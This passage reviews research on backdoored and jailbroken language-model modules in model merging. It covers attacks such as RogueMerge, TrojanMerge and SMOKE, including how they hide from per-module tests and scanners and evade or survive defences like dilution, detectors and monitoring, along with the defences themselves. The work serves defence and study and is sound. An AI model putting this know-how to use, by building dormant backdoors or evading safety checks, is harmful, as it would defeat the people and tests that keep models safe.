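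The table shows the average ASR, in percent, over four of the algorithms. "Familiar" prompts are new ones of the same kind as the attacker's training examples. "Unfamiliar" prompts come from other sources or, for the first two aims, belong to other contributors' tasks.

| Aim | Prompts | No attack | LoBAM | Merge Hijacking | Ordinary fine-tuning | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Familiar | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
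| Backdoor | Unfamiliar | 0 | 51.9 | 0 | 0 | 99.3 |
| Prompt injection | Familiar | 29.5 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.8 | 48.3 |
| Prompt injection | Unfamiliar | 34.6 | 44.4 | 42.0 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Jailbreaking | Familiar | 2.0 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 77.3 |
| Jailbreaking | Unfamiliar | 27.0 | 53.5 | 40.8 | 39.9 | 68.3 |
| System prompt extraction | Familiar | 7.8 | 39.8 | 16.3 | 11.0 | 78.0 |
| System prompt extraction | Unfamiliar | 8.0 | 39.4 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 78.9 |

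RogueMerge did best in every row, but its lead varied a lot. According to the paper's abstract, it raises backdoor success from 20% to 100% and jailbreaking success from 20% to 80%, but those figures are for familiar prompts. With unfamiliar prompts, LoBAM's backdoor already worked about half the time, and RogueMerge's lead in jailbreaking was 15 percentage points instead of 59.

RogueMerge improved prompt injection least, reaching 48.3%, compared with 29.5% for an unattacked merged model and 43.3% for Merge Hijacking. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the base model, which often follows injected instructions incorrectly. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a more capable model, RogueMerge reached 57% and 56.5%, but Qwen also had higher rates without an attack, especially on unfamiliar prompts. With task arithmetic, the attack added 23 and 13 points on Qwen and 20 and 13 on LLaMA, so a better base model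 raised the totals more than it raised the effect of the attack.

The merging algorithm made little difference to the backdoor, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 96% with all six algorithms. The ASR for jailbreaking varied more. On familiar prompts, it was 76% with task arithmetic but rose to 92% with TIES, which removes conflicting changes, and 89% with DARE, which removes random ones. It was only 54% with DELLA, which is more likely to drop small changes than large ones.

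Someone choosing modules by their test scores might well have picked RogueMerge's malicious module. For three of the four attack aims, it scored slightly better at following instructions than a clean module with the same official purpose. It scored slightly worse for the fourth aim, jailbreaking. All 16 malicious merges in the main comparison also had a higher average score than their clean counterparts, probably because RogueMerge, unlike ordinary contributors, trains its module to stay useful after merging. LoBAM's backdoored module followed instructions worse than the unmodified base model, which could have discouraged people from choosing it.

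Diluting the malicious module weakens the attacks somewhat. Jailbreaking success fell from 88% to 64% as the number of merged modules rose to five. The attacks worked throughout the usual range of merging coefficients, from 0.25 to 0.4, but were slightly weaker at the lower end. A coefficient of 0.1 would probably weaken them further, but people seldom use one that low because it also weakens the module's useful skills.

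One module can also be used for both a backdoor and jailbreaking. A combined version had an attack success rate of 99.5% for the backdoor and 65.7% for jailbreaking, close to the results of separate modules.

### What the tests assume

In these experiments, someone has already chosen the malicious module, and most of the merges combine at most eight modules. The backdoor is present before merging, so a receiver who happened to try the trigger on the module would find it. In later attacks, trying the trigger before merging would not reveal the backdoor.

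The most important assumption is that all the modules come from the same base model. A task vector is a list of changes to particular weights, and it works only if those weights have the same function in the model that receives it. An attacker can see which base models are popular but cannot be sure which version a stranger will use.

Zhang and colleagues tested a mild mismatch by training the malicious module for the original LLaMA 3 and the honest modules for AstroLLaMA, a further-trained version of LLaMA 3. The backdoor's attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 84.3%, while the rate for jailbreaking hardly changed, from 69.8% to 71.5%. They attribute the difference to the backdoor's greater sensitivity to small changes in the weights.

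AstroLLaMA is a close relative of LLaMA 3, so the result is weak evidence about whether the attack works on base models with separate origins. Honest merging also works poorly on such models, as McMahan and colleagues found when they averaged networks with different starting weights. A mismatch large enough to stop the attack might therefore also make the merged model too poor to keep.

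## Can modules that are harmless alone become harmful when merged?

The attacks in the previous section leave a working backdoor in the published module, where a test might find it. A common precaution is therefore to check each module separately and merge only those that pass. One bad module can compromise the whole merged model, but in *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether modules that are harmless alone could also become harmful when merged.

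Modules that are harmless alone might become harmful when merged because their changes to the model's weights add up. Suppose a model stops refusing harmful requests if a certain weight rises by more than 1.0, and two modules each raise it by 0.6. Each module passes a safety test on its own. If a user adds both at full strength, the weight rises by 1.2 and the merged model fails the test.

Averaging the two modules would raise the weight by only 0.6, so an attack this simple would often fail. The average of safe modules lies between them, so it can be harmful only if there is a harmful region between them. An attacker can arrange this with two weights. Suppose raising the first weight by 1 is harmful, but only while the second stays near its original value. One module changes the two weights by +1 and +3, and the other by +1 and −3. Both are safe alone because they move the second weight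 far from its original value. Their average changes the weights by +1 and 0, so the harmful change remains and the changes that masked it cancel out.

Modules built without malicious intent seem to become harmful only rarely when merged, at least in pairs. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that merging all ten pairs of five task-specific language models produced models that complied with almost no harmful requests. An attacker has to design the harmful effect, which is called a merge-activated backdoor because it is absent from a module on its own and appears after merging. Some of these attacks also need a trigger, while others remove the merged model's refusals altogether.

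### Attacks that need several modules

In MergeBackdoor, an attack by Wang and colleagues, the attacker trains a group of modules together. The training aims to make each module give the right answer even when the trigger is present, but to make a simulated merge of the group give the attacker's answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers, the text classifier BERT and two language models, using six image and six text datasets. Before merging, the attack success rate (ASR) was no better than random guessing (10% for a dataset with ten equally common classes). After merging, it was nearly 100%. The attack worked with plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, as long as the settings produced a merged model that could still do its ordinary job. It also worked when the merge included clean modules. Training took only about five hours of computing for a pair of the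 smaller models and 24 hours for each language-model dataset, according to the instructions published with the code.

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026), from Mercedes-Benz's North American research arm, applies the idea to adapters, without a trigger. Each adapter has a plausible purpose, such as doing mathematics or changing a text's style. The model still refuses harmful requests when it has only one of the adapters, but complies with plainly worded ones when it has the whole set. The paper reports high attack success rates on several models. *Colluding LoRA Emergent Harm*, an entry in the security company Promptfoo's vulnerability catalogue, lists these models as Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B.

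TrojanMerge, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, describe, also needs no trigger. The attacker first estimates which part of the weights is most important for refusing harmful requests. Call the change that removes it H. The attacker then splits this change between two modules so that their average is H. Any such split has the form H + M and H − M, where M is a mask like the ±3 in the example. If a user gives the modules weights of x and 1 − x, the merged change is

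x · (H + M) + (1 − x) · (H − M) = H + (2x − 1) · M

The mask disappears when the weights are equal, but 80% of it remains at weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The experiments on Mistral fit this pattern. The merged model gave harmful answers to 84.8% of harmful requests at weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but to only 46.9% at 0.9 and 0.1. Scaling down the sum of the two changes also weakens the attack, because it shrinks H. On Llama 3, the rate of harmful answers fell from about 81% to 20% when the user multiplied the sum by 0.4, which leaves each module with a coefficient of 0.2.

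When models were merged in equal proportions by task arithmetic, 71.9% of answers were harmful on Llama 2, 81.0% on Llama 3 and 85.4% on Mistral. Merging the unaltered versions of the same models gave 1.9%, 3.1% and 24.0%. These figures favour the attacker because, where Li and colleagues do not specify the merging settings, they searched for the ones that made the attack most successful.

Three of the six modules were also clearly less safe on their own than the unmodified versions, although the paper's abstract describes their safety as comparable. The share of harmful answers rose from 3.1% to 26.3% for one of the Llama 2 models, from 8.1% to 29.0% for the other, and from 1.0% to 23.3% for one of the Llama 3 models. A platform that compared these three with the originals would have reason to reject them. Both Mistral modules fell from 64.1% to below 50% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge,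 so few people would choose them over the originals.

Li and colleagues also tried a safety-aware merging method that sets the weights itself. It gave almost all the weight to one of the two modules. They count this as a failure of the defence because the result doesn't combine the modules. But by the formula above, this weighting leaves the mask in place, so the user would get something close to one of the original modules instead of a model that answers every harmful request.

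Attacks with several modules fit image generators more naturally, because users often load one adapter for a subject and another for a style. *LoRango* (2026) describes a pair of useful adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion. When a user loads both, the model produces an image the attacker chose, whatever the prompt, so the presence of the second adapter acts as the trigger. The attack succeeded 97.9% of the time on one version of Stable Diffusion and 98.7% on another, compared with 2.8% to 4.6% when only one adapter was present.

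### An attack that needs one module

All of these attacks require the user to combine modules that the attacker prepared to work together. SMOKE, an attack introduced by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, removes that requirement. The attacker publishes a single module without knowing what others will merge it with or how. The other modules only have to come from the same base model.

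SMOKE is designed to make the merged model comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. Like RogueMerge, it simulates merges during training and searches for the ones that would most suppress the attack. It also requires the module to refuse harmful requests before merging, with or without the trigger. The search is essential. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with random changes, the ASR after merging was at most 12.5%.

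Tests of the attack used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3.5 9B. With the malicious module alone, the models refused all 120 test requests. After that module was merged with one or two honest ones, the models complied with 86% to 96% of requests that contained the trigger, depending on the model and the merging method. These figures count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance. A stricter count, limited to answers that another language model judged harmful, gave 72% to 86%.

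The merged models were sometimes unsafe even without the trigger. By the stricter count, Gemma gave harmful answers to about a third of ordinary harmful requests after a TIES merge, and a user who ran a standard safety test would probably notice this. Qwen gave no harmful answers to these requests after any of the merges, so the same test would not have revealed a problem.

The attacker presents the module as a way to make models safer, and on ordinary tests it does make them safer. On Llama, adding it to a merge of a coding module and a multilingual module raised the safety score from 73.75% to 83.33%. The coding score fell from 78.3% to 71.6%, but a developer might accept that loss in exchange for better safety.

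SMOKE's main weakness is that merging in more models dilutes the malicious module. Its ASR was 91.67% in a plain average of two models, 87.5% with three, 16.67% with four and zero with six. The malicious module's coefficient was 0.33 in the average of three and 0.25 in the average of four, so the 0.3 usually used in task arithmetic lies between a setting where SMOKE worked and one where it mostly failed. The module that Zhang and colleagues made with RogueMerge still worked at 0.25, but it did not have to hide its backdoor before merging.

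Coefficients of 1.0 avoid this dilution but can make the merged model unsafe in another way. Chen and colleagues merged seven Qwen models at that strength, including the malicious one. Each had complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests on its own, but the merged model complied with 92.5%, even without the trigger. They suggest that the modules' safety-related changes interfered with one another. They did not repeat the merge without the malicious module, so it is unclear how much of the damage the other six would have caused.

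### Does such a module have to be close to the edge?

Chen and colleagues support the attack with a theorem about the safe region, the set of all weight settings at which the model still refuses harmful requests that contain the trigger. More exactly, its loss on those refusals must stay at or below a chosen threshold. Suppose merging can move a model's weights by a distance of at most ρ. The theorem has two parts:

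1. There is a model inside the safe region that merging can push out of it.
2. Every such model lies within a distance ρ of the region's edge.

If a model starts 5 units inside the edge of the region where it is harmless, and merging moves it by at most 3 units, it ends up at least 2 units inside. So a merge-activated backdoor can exist only in a model that starts close enough to the edge for a merge to carry it across.

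The first part also assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the weights, that some weight settings are unsafe, and that at some point on the edge of the safe region, a possible merging change raises the loss. A model just inside that point can then cross the edge by moving in that direction. But the proof covers only a short step. A real merge is longer and could in principle cross a narrow unsafe strip and land in another safe area. The proof therefore shows that some merging change would activate the backdoor, but not that a particular user's merge would.

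Chen and colleagues conclude that the malicious module sits in an extremely fragile spot that ordinary training is unlikely to reach. The theorem alone does not establish this. If ρ is large, much of the safe region may be within reach of the edge, including where honest models are. An honest model could also be near the edge by chance, so being there is not evidence of malice.

The experiments are better evidence that the backdoor's dormancy is fragile. When the researchers briefly trained the Qwen module on more examples of refusals, the backdoor became active before any merge and succeeded 95.83% of the time. Rounding the Llama module's weights to 8 bits also activated its backdoor. Brief training on ordinary instructions did not, so the direction of a change to the weights seems to matter as well as its size.

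### Would anyone merge the right modules?

| Attack | Aim | What the attacker supplies | Models tested | Success before merging | Success after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MergeBackdoor | The attacker's answer when the trigger is present | A group of modules trained together | Image classifiers, BERT, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | Chance level | Nearly 100% |
| Colluding LoRA | Compliance with harmful requests, no trigger | A particular set of adapters | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 2B | Low | High |
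| TrojanMerge | Compliance with harmful requests, no trigger | Two modules | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral | 3–29% | 72–85% |
| LoRango | The attacker's choice of image | A matched pair of adapters | Two versions of Stable Diffusion | 3–5% | 98–99% |
| SMOKE | Compliance with harmful requests that contain a trigger | One module | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0% | 86–96% |

Suppose a site offers 1,000 adapters for one base model, and a user picks two at random. The chance of picking one particular pair is 1 in 499,500, while the chance that the two include one particular adapter is 1 in 500. By this measure, an attack like SMOKE is about a thousand times as likely to reach a given user as one that needs a matched pair.

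Promptfoo points out that an attacker could encourage people to combine the adapters by recommending it on their description pages. A mathematics adapter that suggests a matching coding adapter would not look strange. But an attacker who can persuade people to install two adapters could probably persuade some of them to install one with an ordinary backdoor. Splitting the attack helps mainly if the hosting site scans each upload well enough to catch an ordinary backdoor.

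SMOKE doesn't require such persuasion, but it works only if developers want a safety module, merge it at sufficient strength and accept some loss of other skills. Merging is fairly common. Chen and colleagues count more than 160 merged models derived from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct alone.

### How many combinations would a platform have to test?

*Colluding LoRA* argues that nobody can check every combination. For 1,000 adapters, there are 499,500 pairs, about 166 million sets of three and about 41 billion sets of four. If each test takes one minute, one machine would need 347 days to test the pairs and 316 years to test the sets of three. Testing each pair with four merging methods at five strengths would take about 19 years.

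A large platform could test every pair, though. It could divide the work among many machines, and once it had tested the existing adapters, each new one would add only 1,000 pairs, or about 17 hours of testing at one minute per pair. Testing every set of three or more would be much less practical, and an attacker who knows that a platform tests pairs could divide the harmful change among three adapters.

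A module like SMOKE's is different because it becomes harmful when merged with almost any other module. The platform could therefore merge each upload with one or two trusted modules and test the result, which takes about a thousand tests instead of half a million. However, tests that don't include the trigger could miss the harm, because without it the merged model may look safer than before, as it did on Llama.

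Whoever merges the modules has only one combination to test. An ordinary set of harmful requests should be enough to detect TrojanMerge and Colluding LoRA, because neither attack uses a trigger, but it can miss the backdoor in the other attacks on language models. Chen and colleagues tried a detector that examines incoming prompts for signs of a trigger. It did little better than guessing on the malicious modules, but on the merged models it separated prompts with and without the trigger almost perfectly. However, the detector was given prompts that contained the real trigger, which a developer testing a model before release would not have.

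## How can malicious modules be detected or neutralised?

Someone who merges other people's modules can check each one for backdoors beforehand, change how they combine them, or test and clean the finished model. A digital signature can show who published a module but not what the module does, so it can't replace these defences.

### Before merging: finding backdoors in the weights

Testing a module with sample prompts takes time and will probably miss a backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks LoRA adapters without running the model.

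The detector relies on the simplicity of backdoors. A rule such as "if this word appears, write that" should leave a simpler mark on the weights than a real skill does. Any matrix of weight changes is a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength called its singular value, and a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 such patterns per matrix. If σ₁ is the largest singular value and πⱼ is the share of the total that belongs to pattern j, the detector calculates five statistics:

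1. The largest singular value, σ₁.
2. The norm, or overall size, of the change.
3. The share of the strongest pattern, σ₁ / Σ σⱼ.
4. The entropy, −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, which is low when a few patterns dominate.
5. The kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

Suppose a clean adapter has four patterns with strengths of 3, 3, 2 and 2. The largest share of the total is 0.3, and the entropy is 1.37. If a backdoored adapter has strengths of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the largest share is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.94.

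The attention part of a layer has four weight matrices, called the query, key, value and output projections. Calculating the five statistics for each of these matrices in one late layer gives 20 numbers per adapter. A simple classifier then turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the adapter is malicious.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of three models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B), using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per model. Each classifier was 100% accurate on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones.

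No single statistic would have been enough for all three models. Kurtosis worked best on Llama, entropy on Gemma, and the share of the strongest pattern on Qwen. The overall size of the change was the weakest statistic on every model, only slightly better than guessing, so a platform could not find these backdoors by looking for unusually large adapters.

Fifty clean adapters are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of clean adapters has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 of them. The same detector would raise about 720 false alarms on a site with 36,000 adapters.

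The detector also needs labelled examples for every model family, because the statistics differ more between families than between clean and malicious adapters. The training and test backdoors used the same two kinds of trigger, a rare word and an ordinary-looking phrase, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the detector would catch unfamiliar attacks. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector.

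The detector reads only attention weights, so it seems unable to detect LoRATK, a known attack that stores its backdoor in the feed-forward weights and can leave an honest adapter's attention weights untouched. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which merging such a backdoor into a Qwen model with four billion weights cut its refusal rate from 98–99% to 9–10%, while accuracy on the adapter's official task changed by about one percentage point or less. Adding the feed-forward weights to the detector would be straightforward, but its classifier would need to be retrained and tested again.

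### Why another weight check found nothing

In the RogueMerge tests, Zhang and colleagues tried to detect the malicious module by measuring the average distance between each task vector's direction and the directions of the others. For the jailbreaking attack, the malicious module's average distance was 0.9634, within the range of 0.9625 to 0.9798 for honest modules. Sorting the task vectors into groups did not help either. The separation between malicious and honest vectors scored 0.02, where 0 means overlapping and 1 means completely separate.

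This is compatible with the 100% result because both the methods and the attacks were different. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined the patterns inside each adapter and had 500 labelled examples to learn from. Their backdoors came from ordinary data poisoning and produced a fixed word. In some heavily poisoned Llama adapters, that word was among the top few when the researchers translated the strongest pattern into vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues compared whole task vectors without labelled examples, and RogueMerge trains its modules to survive merging. The task vectors of benign modules for different jobs already point in very different directions, so a malicious module's vector does not stand out.

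Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test their detector on RogueMerge, SMOKE or any other attack designed for merging. It might work on some of them, but its perfect score is evidence only about simple backdoors in single adapters.

### Correcting a suspect adapter

A user who can't tell whether an adapter is malicious could try to suppress any backdoor in it. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this by adjusting the model's activations while it runs, without changing any weights. The method assumes that the base model is trustworthy.

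For each layer, LoRA-Patch calculates a refusal direction:

r = (average activations on harmful prompts) − (average activations on harmless prompts)

It does this once for the base model alone and once with the adapter. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a clean adapter changed the refusal direction moderately, while five backdoored adapters changed it much more, even though none of the prompts contained a trigger. LoRA-Patch then pushes the activations h in the last eight layers back towards refusal:

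h(new) = h + 1.1 · b + 0.6 · o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction perpendicular to b. Both have length 1. Calculating these directions takes less than 20 seconds.

Huo and colleagues tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) in percent, averaged over five attacks. CROW cleans a model by training it to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer.

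| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | CROW | LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7 | 72.7 | 75.0 | 71.7 | 40.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2 | 78.6 | 75.8 | 78.6 | 50.1 |

LoRA-Patch was clearly the best of these methods, and it lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by only one or two percentage points. But the backdoors still worked 39% to 50% of the time. With adapters for common-sense questions, LoRA-Patch reduced the attack success rate on Mistral only from 78.6% to 71.1%.

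Adjusting early or middle layers instead of late ones left the model unable to solve any of the mathematics problems. Accuracy on mathematics does not measure whether the adjusted model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Attackers who knew about LoRA-Patch could weaken it. It cut the attack success rate by an average of 56% of its original value against ordinary malicious adapters, but by only 22% against adapters made to resist it. Huo and colleagues tested single adapters, so LoRA-Patch's effect on merged models is unknown.

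### During merging: diluting the backdoor

Merging models can itself act as a defence. According to *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025), Arora and colleagues reported in 2024 that combining several backdoored models can cancel their backdoors, a result they called a "free lunch".

Dilution also stopped SMOKE in large averages, but the protection comes from the smaller coefficients, not the number of models. With five models, Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 4% in a plain average and 95% when the coefficient stayed at 1.0.

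Pawlak and colleagues tested dilution by merging one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones trained on the same task, giving each a coefficient of 0.1. An ordinary patch backdoor almost disappeared, working only 0.2% of the time on one dataset and 0.3% on another. BadMerging still worked 27% of the time on the first dataset and 84% on the second. Pawlak and colleagues also developed a stronger version of BadMerging, which worked 97% of the time on the first and almost 100% on the second.

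BadMerging resists dilution partly because its patch exploits a weakness that honest modules also inherit from the base model. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found in *From Parameters to Feature Space* that the patch fooled a car classifier 79% of the time before any merging, although the attacker had no part in training that classifier. RogueMerge resists dilution because its training includes low coefficients.

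Zhang and colleagues also tried capping the size of task vectors, as servers do with updates in federated learning. They measured usefulness as the average score, with the unmodified base model set to 100. Without a cap, the backdoored merged model scored 132 and had an attack success rate of 99.3%.

| Cap | Backdoor ASR | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 132 |
| Loose | 80% | 130 |
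| Medium | 40.5% | 123 |
| Tight | 0% | 112 |

They call the loss of usefulness prohibitive, but the merge with the medium cap scored 123, the same as a merge without the malicious module, so the cap only removed the advantage the module had brought. Even with the tight cap, the merged model was still better than the base model. However, an operator would have to cap honest merges too, which would presumably make them less useful. Capping was also much less effective against system prompt extraction, which still succeeded 66% of the time with the tight cap, compared with 78% without a cap.

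### Subtracting a backdoor

If a backdoor is a change to the weights, subtracting that change should remove it. Pawlak and colleagues define a backdoor vector as the difference between a backdoored model and a clean model fine-tuned for the same task:

BV = θ(backdoored) − θ(clean)

The person merging the modules cannot calculate the attacker's vector, because they don't have the clean version of the attacker's model. Pawlak and colleagues therefore suggest that defenders plant a backdoor of their own, triggered by a white square for example, and subtract its vector from the merged model:

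θ(defended) = θ(merged) − λ · BV(own)

This works only to the extent that the two backdoors resemble each other. The cosine similarity between the vectors of BadMerging and a simple patch backdoor ranged from 0.50 to 0.67 across datasets.

Suppose the attacker's vector changes two weights by 1 and 0, and the defender's vector is 0.6 and 0.8, which gives a cosine of 0.6. The best multiple to subtract is 0.6, which leaves 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 and 0 − 0.48 = −0.48. This remainder has a length of 0.8, only a fifth less than the attacker's original change. The subtraction has also altered the second weight, which the attacker did not change, and this could make the model worse at its ordinary tasks.

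In the experiments, subtraction reduced BadMerging's attack success rate from 27% to 17–21% on one dataset, and from 84% to 65–67% on the other. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. But subtraction had almost no effect on the strengthened attack, which still succeeded 89–95% of the time on the first dataset and more than 99% of the time on the second.

### Adding an anti-backdoor vector

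Zhu and colleagues add a vector instead of subtracting one. They train an extra model to resist backdoors and mix its task vector τ(anti) with that of the merged model, τ(merged):

θ(new) = θ₀ + (1 − α) · τ(merged) + α · τ(anti)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. To train the extra model, they work with the models' features instead of their weights:

1. They separate the merged model's features into a part that helps identify the object and a part that doesn't.
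2. They search for changes to the input that strongly affect the second part but leave the first alone. These changes stand in for the unknown trigger.
3. They train the extra model so that mixtures of its features with those of the merged model give the right answer in spite of these changes.

Training on mixed features works as a substitute for training on mixed weights because, for models with a common base, the two give similar results:

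f(α · θ₁ + (1 − α) · θ₂) ≈ α · f(θ₁) + (1 − α) · f(θ₂)

Here f gives the features of a model whose weights are in brackets. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error is at most α(1 − α) · M · d² / 2, where d is the distance between the two models and M is an upper limit on how sharply the features curve between them. The factor α(1 − α) is 0.25 for an equal mixture but only 0.09 when α is 0.9. The approximation is therefore most reliable when one model dominates, and becomes less reliable when fine-tuning has moved the models far apart.

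One experiment merged six image classifiers, one of them malicious, to compare several defences. The table shows, as percentages, the attack success rate (ASR) on the task under attack and the average accuracy over all six tasks. PAM is a general defence that trains a model to tolerate small changes to its weights.

| Defence | ASR, BadMerging | Accuracy, BadMerging | ASR, LoBAM | Accuracy, LoBAM |
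|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 63.6 | 86.1 | 58.4 |
| Subtracting a backdoor vector | 64.2 | 42.9 | 8.6 | 38.8 |
| PAM | 4.4 | 46.7 | 3.1 | 52.2 |
| Adding an anti-backdoor vector | 0.5 | 58.7 | 3.8 | 54.5 |

Subtraction did far more harm here than in the tests by Pawlak and colleagues. Their main tests merged models for a single task, while this merge had to preserve six different skills.

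The anti-backdoor vector nearly eliminated both attacks on the targeted task, but it came with some large losses in accuracy that are not visible in the average. Under BadMerging, accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.2% to 45.7%. When Zhu and colleagues adapted the attack to their defence, it still succeeded only 2.4% of the time, compared with almost 100% without a defence.

The method needs a collection of suitable pictures, and the researchers used 10,000. They and Pawlak and colleagues tested their methods only on image models, so neither result shows how to protect a merged language model.

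### Cleaning by further training

Fine-tuning on clean data may overwrite a backdoor. Another option is distillation, which trains the suspect model to imitate a trusted model's answers. Zhang and colleagues applied both to RogueMerge's malicious module before merging it, so their results do not show the effect of cleaning the merged model instead. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after merging, in percent.

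| Aim of the attack | No cleaning | Fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 99.3 | 98.3 | 59.8 |
| Prompt injection | 49.0 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Jailbreaking | 69.8 | 58.3 | 65.5 |
| System prompt extraction | 78.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |

Distillation helped noticeably only against the backdoor, and fine-tuning only against jailbreaking. The researchers also tried removing the weights most important to each attack, which required examples of that attack. They describe the effect as slight, but removing these weights cut the success rate of system prompt extraction from 78% to 37.3% and hardly affected usefulness.

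Chen and colleagues cleaned Qwen models attacked with SMOKE at both stages. The next table shows how often, in percent, the merged model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

| Cleaning method | Module cleaned before merging | Cleaned after task arithmetic | Cleaned after TIES | Cleaned after DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95–96 | 95.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Pruning | 0 | 25.0 | 81.7 | 2.5 |
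| Fine-tuning on refusals | 94–95 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| CROW | 0 | 0 | 89.2 | 0 |

Whether cleaning worked better before or after merging depended on the method. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, and CROW both worked perfectly on the module but failed when applied after a TIES merge. Fine-tuning was the only method that worked reasonably well every time on merged models. But fine-tuning the module before merging activated its dormant backdoor, and after a TIES merge the model complied with 63% of harmful requests even without the trigger.

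CROW and pruning barely affected the backdoors in the LoRA-Patch tests. SMOKE may be easier to remove because its module must stay close to the point where the backdoor becomes active, so small changes can disturb it. The training data may also matter, since half of the examples Chen and colleagues used for CROW were safety examples. Their cleaning results cover only harmful compliance, so the cleaned models may also have lost useful skills.

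### Testing and monitoring the merged model

The standard versions of RogueMerge's jailbreaking, prompt injection and system prompt extraction attacks work without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues accept that a defender who tries suitable harmful prompts would detect them, so they also made versions that need a trigger. Without the trigger, the merged models' attack success rates differed from those of clean ones by at most 3.5 percentage points, while the triggered attacks were about as successful as the standard versions.

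A defender could search for a backdoor's trigger or for the output it causes. BAIT, a scanner that tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, gave RogueMerge's backdoor a suspicion score of 0.38, below its alarm threshold of 0.85. Another scanner's 20 best guesses did not include the real trigger. Scanners that look for a fixed output are even less suited to a backdoor like SMOKE's, which produces a different harmful answer to each request. CHORUS tests how readily an adapter imitates refusals instead of searching for the trigger, but it works only for backdoors that make a model refuse requests.

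Monitoring a model in use has the advantage that the attacker must eventually send the trigger. ConfGuard, for example, flags runs of words that a model produces with unusually high confidence. Chen and colleagues tested it on SMOKE using F1, a score that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. ConfGuard scored 0% on the malicious modules alone, which refused every request, so there were no harmful answers to detect. On the merged models, it scored between 78% and 87%.

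Half of the prompts in that test contained the trigger. In real use, nearly all prompts would be harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Zhang and colleagues did not include monitors of this kind in their RogueMerge tests.

### How the defences compare

| Defence | What it needs | What it was tested on | Where it failed or remains untested |
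|---|---|---|---|
| Weight detector | Labelled clean and malicious adapters for each model family | Simple backdoors in single adapters | Untested on merging attacks; reads only attention weights |
| Comparing task vectors | Several modules to compare | RogueMerge | Malicious and honest modules overlapped |
| LoRA-Patch | A trusted base model, and harmful and harmless prompts | Five backdoors in single adapters | ASR still 39–50%; weaker against attackers who knew about it |
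| Dilution | Small merging coefficients | SMOKE, BadMerging and a patch backdoor | SMOKE with two or three models; BadMerging even with ten |
| Capping task vectors | A suitable cap | RogueMerge | System prompt extraction; the tight cap reduced usefulness |
| Subtracting a backdoor vector | A backdoor planted by the defender | BadMerging and LoBAM on image models | The strengthened attack; large accuracy losses with six tasks |
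| Adding an anti-backdoor vector | A collection of suitable pictures | BadMerging and LoBAM on image models | Some tasks lost much accuracy; untested on language models |
| Fine-tuning | Clean examples | RogueMerge and SMOKE | RogueMerge's backdoor; activated SMOKE when used before merging |
| Distillation | A trusted model to imitate | RogueMerge | Backdoor ASR still 59.8%; little effect on other aims |
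| Pruning and CROW | For CROW, clean examples | SMOKE and single adapters | SMOKE after a TIES merge; most single adapters |
| Trigger search | Access to the model | RogueMerge | Missed the backdoor |
| Safety tests | Suitable harmful prompts | RogueMerge | Versions that needed a trigger |
| Monitoring in use | Access to the model's word probabilities | SMOKE | Untested on RogueMerge or with realistically rare triggers |

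## How can a conversion service be hijacked, and what do signatures protect?

A model can also get a backdoor from someone who had no part in training or merging it. Whoever controls a converter can write different weights into the new file and return it under the original model's name. The best-known demonstration of this attack used a service that Hugging Face had set up to make model files safer.

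### Why opening a model file can run code

PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has long saved models with pickle, Python's general format for storing data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and a program that loads the file carries them out. These instructions can call other functions, for example to read files or contact another computer. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) explains that an attacker can insert code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. The attacker doesn't need to change the model's weights to do this.

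A backdoor in the weights affects only what the model outputs, whereas code in a pickle file can do anything the program loading it has permission to do.

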